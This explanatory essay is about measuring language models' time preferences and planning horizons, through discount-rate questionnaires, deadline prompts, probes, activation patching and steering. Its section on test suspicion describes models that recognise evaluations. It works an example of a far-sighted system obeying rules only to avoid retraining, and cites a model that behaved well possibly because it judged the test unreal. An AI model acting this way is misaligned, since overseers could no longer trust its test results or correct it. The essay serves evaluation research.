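By this measure the models are several times more patient than people. But the two Qwen models, small open models from Alibaba, answered in the character of a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. When the researchers changed the character to a heroin user in treatment, k rose by a factor of about 1.6 for both models. The estimates may therefore describe the character more than the model.

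The models are patient only compared with people answering the same kind of question. If k = 0.0016 per day held for thirty years, an outcome that far away would have a weight of about 0.05. The forest's later €2 million would count for about €108,000, so a manager with this curve would cut down the trees at once. That prediction is not reliable, because it extrapolates from answers about days and months to decades.

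In a second test, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate one, at which a model switched from "now" to "later". If a model had a stable discount rate, both methods should give about the same k. For Qwen3-4B, the median k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire figure and higher than the human figure. At that rate, $100 in 100 days would be worth about $36 now. For Qwen3-8B, the median was 0.057, but the researchers found a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. So whether these models look more or less patient than people depends on the method, although no people took the second test.

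When the models reasoned in writing before answering, Qwen3-4B switched on fewer questions and Qwen3-8B on more. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 questions when it answered directly and on only 10 when it reasoned first. On many of the others, it kept choosing the immediate sum whatever the alternative. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that money today is useful for immediate needs. In a smaller version of the same offer, it cited inflation over the seven days. Qwen3-8B switched on 12 questions with reasoning, up from 8 without it.

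Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a model's failure to switch between answers as a sign of extreme impatience. It could also be a sign of extreme patience, since a model that always answers "later" never switches either. When Qwen3-8B reasoned as the heroin user, it chose "later" on 22 of the 27 original questions, because waiting might support the character's recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same amount that day.

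The written reasoning was a poor guide to the answers. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, explained why, and then answered "later". On another question it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times. A town that tried to learn the manager's horizon from its explanations could be badly misled.

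For many models, a single discount rate may not describe the answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the extra payment is larger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. A researcher can still fit a discount rate to such answers, but it won't reliably predict the model's next answer.

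### Changing the answer with a prompt

If a few words in the prompt can change a model's time preference, a test of that preference partly measures the prompt's effect. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave models choices between earlier and later rewards under prompts that favoured either the future or the present, and called the difference in the models' choices the *manipulability of time orientation*. Models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt favoured the future. These models adapted their choices only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

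The town could therefore tell the manager to count effects over the next century and expect different answers. But a timber company that could add its own instructions might change those answers back. The town would also need to know how the manager behaves when an instruction is missing or vague, which a test with a clear prompt doesn't measure.

Attitudes to risk are a useful comparison because researchers have tested them more thoroughly than time horizons. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees, and ranked the investments consistently. However, the strength of a preference could change when the researchers reordered the options or added a third that was clearly worse than one of the others. They also trained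 one open model to match risk attitudes chosen in advance, and it did so precisely.

A developer could try to train a discount rate into a model the same way. Success would show that the model picks the intended option from a list, which is much easier than correctly weighing consequences over years of its own decisions.

### An investment that arrives too late

A question that states a time horizon can have a right answer that doesn't depend on the system's own preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Most prompts asked for the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. The researchers varied the horizon (nine lengths from one month to fifty years, or none), the later sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000), the order and labels of the options, and the framing. They gave the resulting 960 prompts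 to 30 models.

The informative horizons are one, two and five years, because only the $20,000 can arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option:

| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
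| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model the researchers studied most closely, chose money that would arrive too late. At these three horizons it nearly always picked whichever option came first, and swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94% of cases, so it wasn't guessing at random. An average of 50% can therefore come from a preference for the first option rather than from anything to do with time.

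Several leading models of the time, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models used a crude rule, "under ten years means the short-term option", without working out what could arrive in time. They point out that at horizons of twenty and fifty years, the order of the options began to affect the smaller Claude models' choices.

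But a model that reasoned correctly would also change its answer at exactly ten years, because the later sum always arrived then. Moving that payment to year seven and asking about an eight-year horizon would distinguish the two explanations, since a model with the crude rule would still take the $20,000.

Even a perfect score wouldn't reveal the model's own horizon, because the model only has to apply the evaluation horizon given in the prompt. A system that secretly cared about the next thousand years could do this as easily as one that cared about nothing after the conversation. Failure isn't evidence of long-term goals either. Qwen3-4B mostly chose the ten-year option at a five-year horizon, and the most likely explanation is that it handled the deadline badly.

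The prompts without a stated horizon come closer to measuring a default preference. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option in 96% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 in 94% and GPT-5.4 in 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 55%, mostly because it tended to choose whichever option was listed second, so this figure is not good evidence of a balanced attitude.

A system doesn't need much patience to choose the ten-year option. Waiting for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 in six months is equivalent to earning about 18.5% a year. A system that discounted at 15% a year would wait, yet it would give a benefit thirty years away only 0.015 times the weight of an immediate one. Choosing the larger later sums takes even less patience.

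When the later sum was $100,000, the answers also conflicted with the questionnaire. At Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0025 per day, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so the model should take the earlier sum. With no horizon stated, it chose the later one about 97% of the time. The setting and the character differed between the two tests, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But predictions based on the questionnaire would almost always have been wrong for this offer. The questionnaire does correctly predict that the model would wait for $300,000 or $500,000.

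### Looking inside the model

Because a model's answers depend so much on wording, researchers have also looked for a time preference in its internal workings. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 processes text in 36 layers, and for each fragment of text, every layer passes 2,560 numbers, called *activations*, to the next. A *probe* is a simple statistical classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from these numbers.

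Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 pairs of answers to train and test probes. Each pair gave a short-term and a long-term answer to the same question, without explicit words about time. For example, when the question was what an organisation should focus on, the short-term answer was firefighting and troubleshooting, and the long-term answer was building culture and capability. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

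The best probe, at layer 26, identified the type of answer correctly 99.2% of the time, or one mistake in 120. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance. The original probe was also right more than 95% of the time on answers that did mention time, so it hadn't just learned the vocabulary of the first set. But a probe at the first layer was right about 80% of the time, which suggests that the wording revealed a good deal about the type of answer.

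The probe behind the 99.2% figure detects whether an answer is about the short or the long term, not which the model prefers, because the researchers supplied the answer themselves and took the activations from the end of it. A forest manager that planned only one year ahead could still recognise a hundred-year plan when it read one.

*Activation patching* provides better evidence about what affects a choice. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes. In one of 71 pairs, the prompts were identical except that one included a sentence setting an eight-month horizon. The model chose $20,000 in six months when the prompt included that sentence and $500,000 in ten years when it didn't. Copying activations at around layers 22 to 24 from the run with the sentence into the run without it switched the answer to the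 earlier sum. Across all the pairs, the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between parts of the text, had the largest effect.

The activations also contained more detail than the answers. In the activations, stated horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered groups. As the model moved from reading the prompt to starting its reply, this ordering gave way to a split between the earlier and the later option. The model may therefore fail the deadline test even when its activations contain information about the deadline.

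### Steering the model towards the long term

If a direction in the activations stands for "long-term", adding it to the activations should change what the model writes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues averaged the activations for the long-term answers at layer 26, subtracted the average for the short-term ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model ran. This technique is called *steering*. They measured its effect by comparing the probabilities the model gave to long-term and short-term answers on 20 new prompts.

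Adding the difference at layer 22 had the strongest effect, multiplying the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise its probability from 50% to about 77%. Subtracting the difference made the model's free-form advice more short-term. When the researchers subtracted still more of it, the text became incoherent.

Although the distinction was easiest to read at layer 26, steering at layers 19 to 22 raised the score two to three times as much as steering there at equal strength. The researchers suggest that later layers hold a clear final version of the information, while a change in the middle layers can still redirect the computation. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A developer who finds a clear signal of a system's horizon may not have found the place where the horizon affects its decisions.

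It is also unclear whether the steering changed more than the model's wording. Another AI model scored how long-term the free-form answers were, partly by looking for words about time, and nobody compared its scores with human ratings. The steered model talked more about resilience and shared purpose, but it had no resources to manage, such as a budget or a forest, so the experiment can't show whether it would have given anything up for the sake of the future.

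These internal results come mainly from one model small enough to run on a laptop, and the patching used a single kind of financial decision. The researchers repeated the patching on nine related models of different sizes. The attention effect peaked at a similar relative depth in all of them, but it was much weaker in the larger ones, apparently because it was spread across more components. That could make a time preference harder to find in the far larger systems that companies sell. Each test also used a single prompt and reply, whereas a planning horizon matters most over a long series of actions.

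### When the system suspects a test

A system's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system suspects it is being tested, so the town would then depend more on watching the manager at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual approach, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop harmful actions before they happen. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

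A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure whether models act on it by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge score each record of a test. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, a newer version of Mythos 5, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model might have behaved better, worse or just more cautiously, and each would require a different correction to the test results.

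Test awareness is a particular problem for measuring horizons, because the systems that give the future the most weight have the most to gain from passing the test. Suppose a manager can gain 10 points now by breaking a rule, but expects its developers to notice and retrain it, so that it would lose 1 point at every later step. A manager with γ = 0.9 values the later losses at 9 points and breaks the rule, while one with γ = 0.99 values them at 99 points and follows it. The town might then reject the short-sighted manager and trust the one with a goal beyond the episode. This is one reason Cohen and colleagues, who proposed the ban on long-term planners, doubt that tests would reveal the danger.

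Suspicion can also make distant consequences seem unreal. If a manager thinks that the forest in a long-horizon test is simulated, it may also think that the consequences end within days and that year forty will never come. Then even a manager that cares about year forty has no reason to plant oaks for it.

A system can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often decided that its targets weren't real people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, because a system might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

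### Separating a plan from an opinion

To measure a planning horizon, the town needs to find out which future events change what the manager does now. It could run two copies of the manager with identical records, except that one copy's records include a new law banning the sale of oak from year forty. If only the copy without the ban repeatedly plants oaks, the manager's plans seem to reach year forty. The town should then move the ban to year four hundred. If the manager still avoids oaks just as strongly, it may only be reacting to the word "ban".

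The town could also tell both copies to count only the next five years. If the ban in year forty still changed what they planted, the manager would be planning beyond the horizon it had been given.

A clear difference in how the copies act shows that the manager plans at least as far as year forty. But if they act alike, the manager may not look that far ahead, may not believe in the law, or may have guessed the purpose of the test. Tests like this can show that a horizon is longer than the town wanted, but can't prove that it is short enough.

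The methods differ in what they could tell the town:

| Method | About the manager's stated preference | About its planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about sums now or later | Which option it names, for that wording and character | Nothing directly, because it carries out no plan |
| Questions with a deadline | Whether its answers fit a horizon in the prompt | Whether it can work to a given horizon, but not which one it would use unprompted |
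| Prompts favouring the present or the future | How easily its answers change | Whether instructions also change its plans, if the town watches its actions |
| Changing one distant event | Little | A date that its plans reach, if its actions change |
| Probes | Whether it distinguishes short-term from long-term options | Possibly which dates it is considering, if researchers train the probe on its own plans |
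| Patching and steering | Which internal parts affect its answers | Which parts affect its plans, if researchers use tasks with many steps |
| Measures of test awareness | Whether it may be answering with testers in mind | Whether its behaviour in a trial may differ from its behaviour in the real forest |
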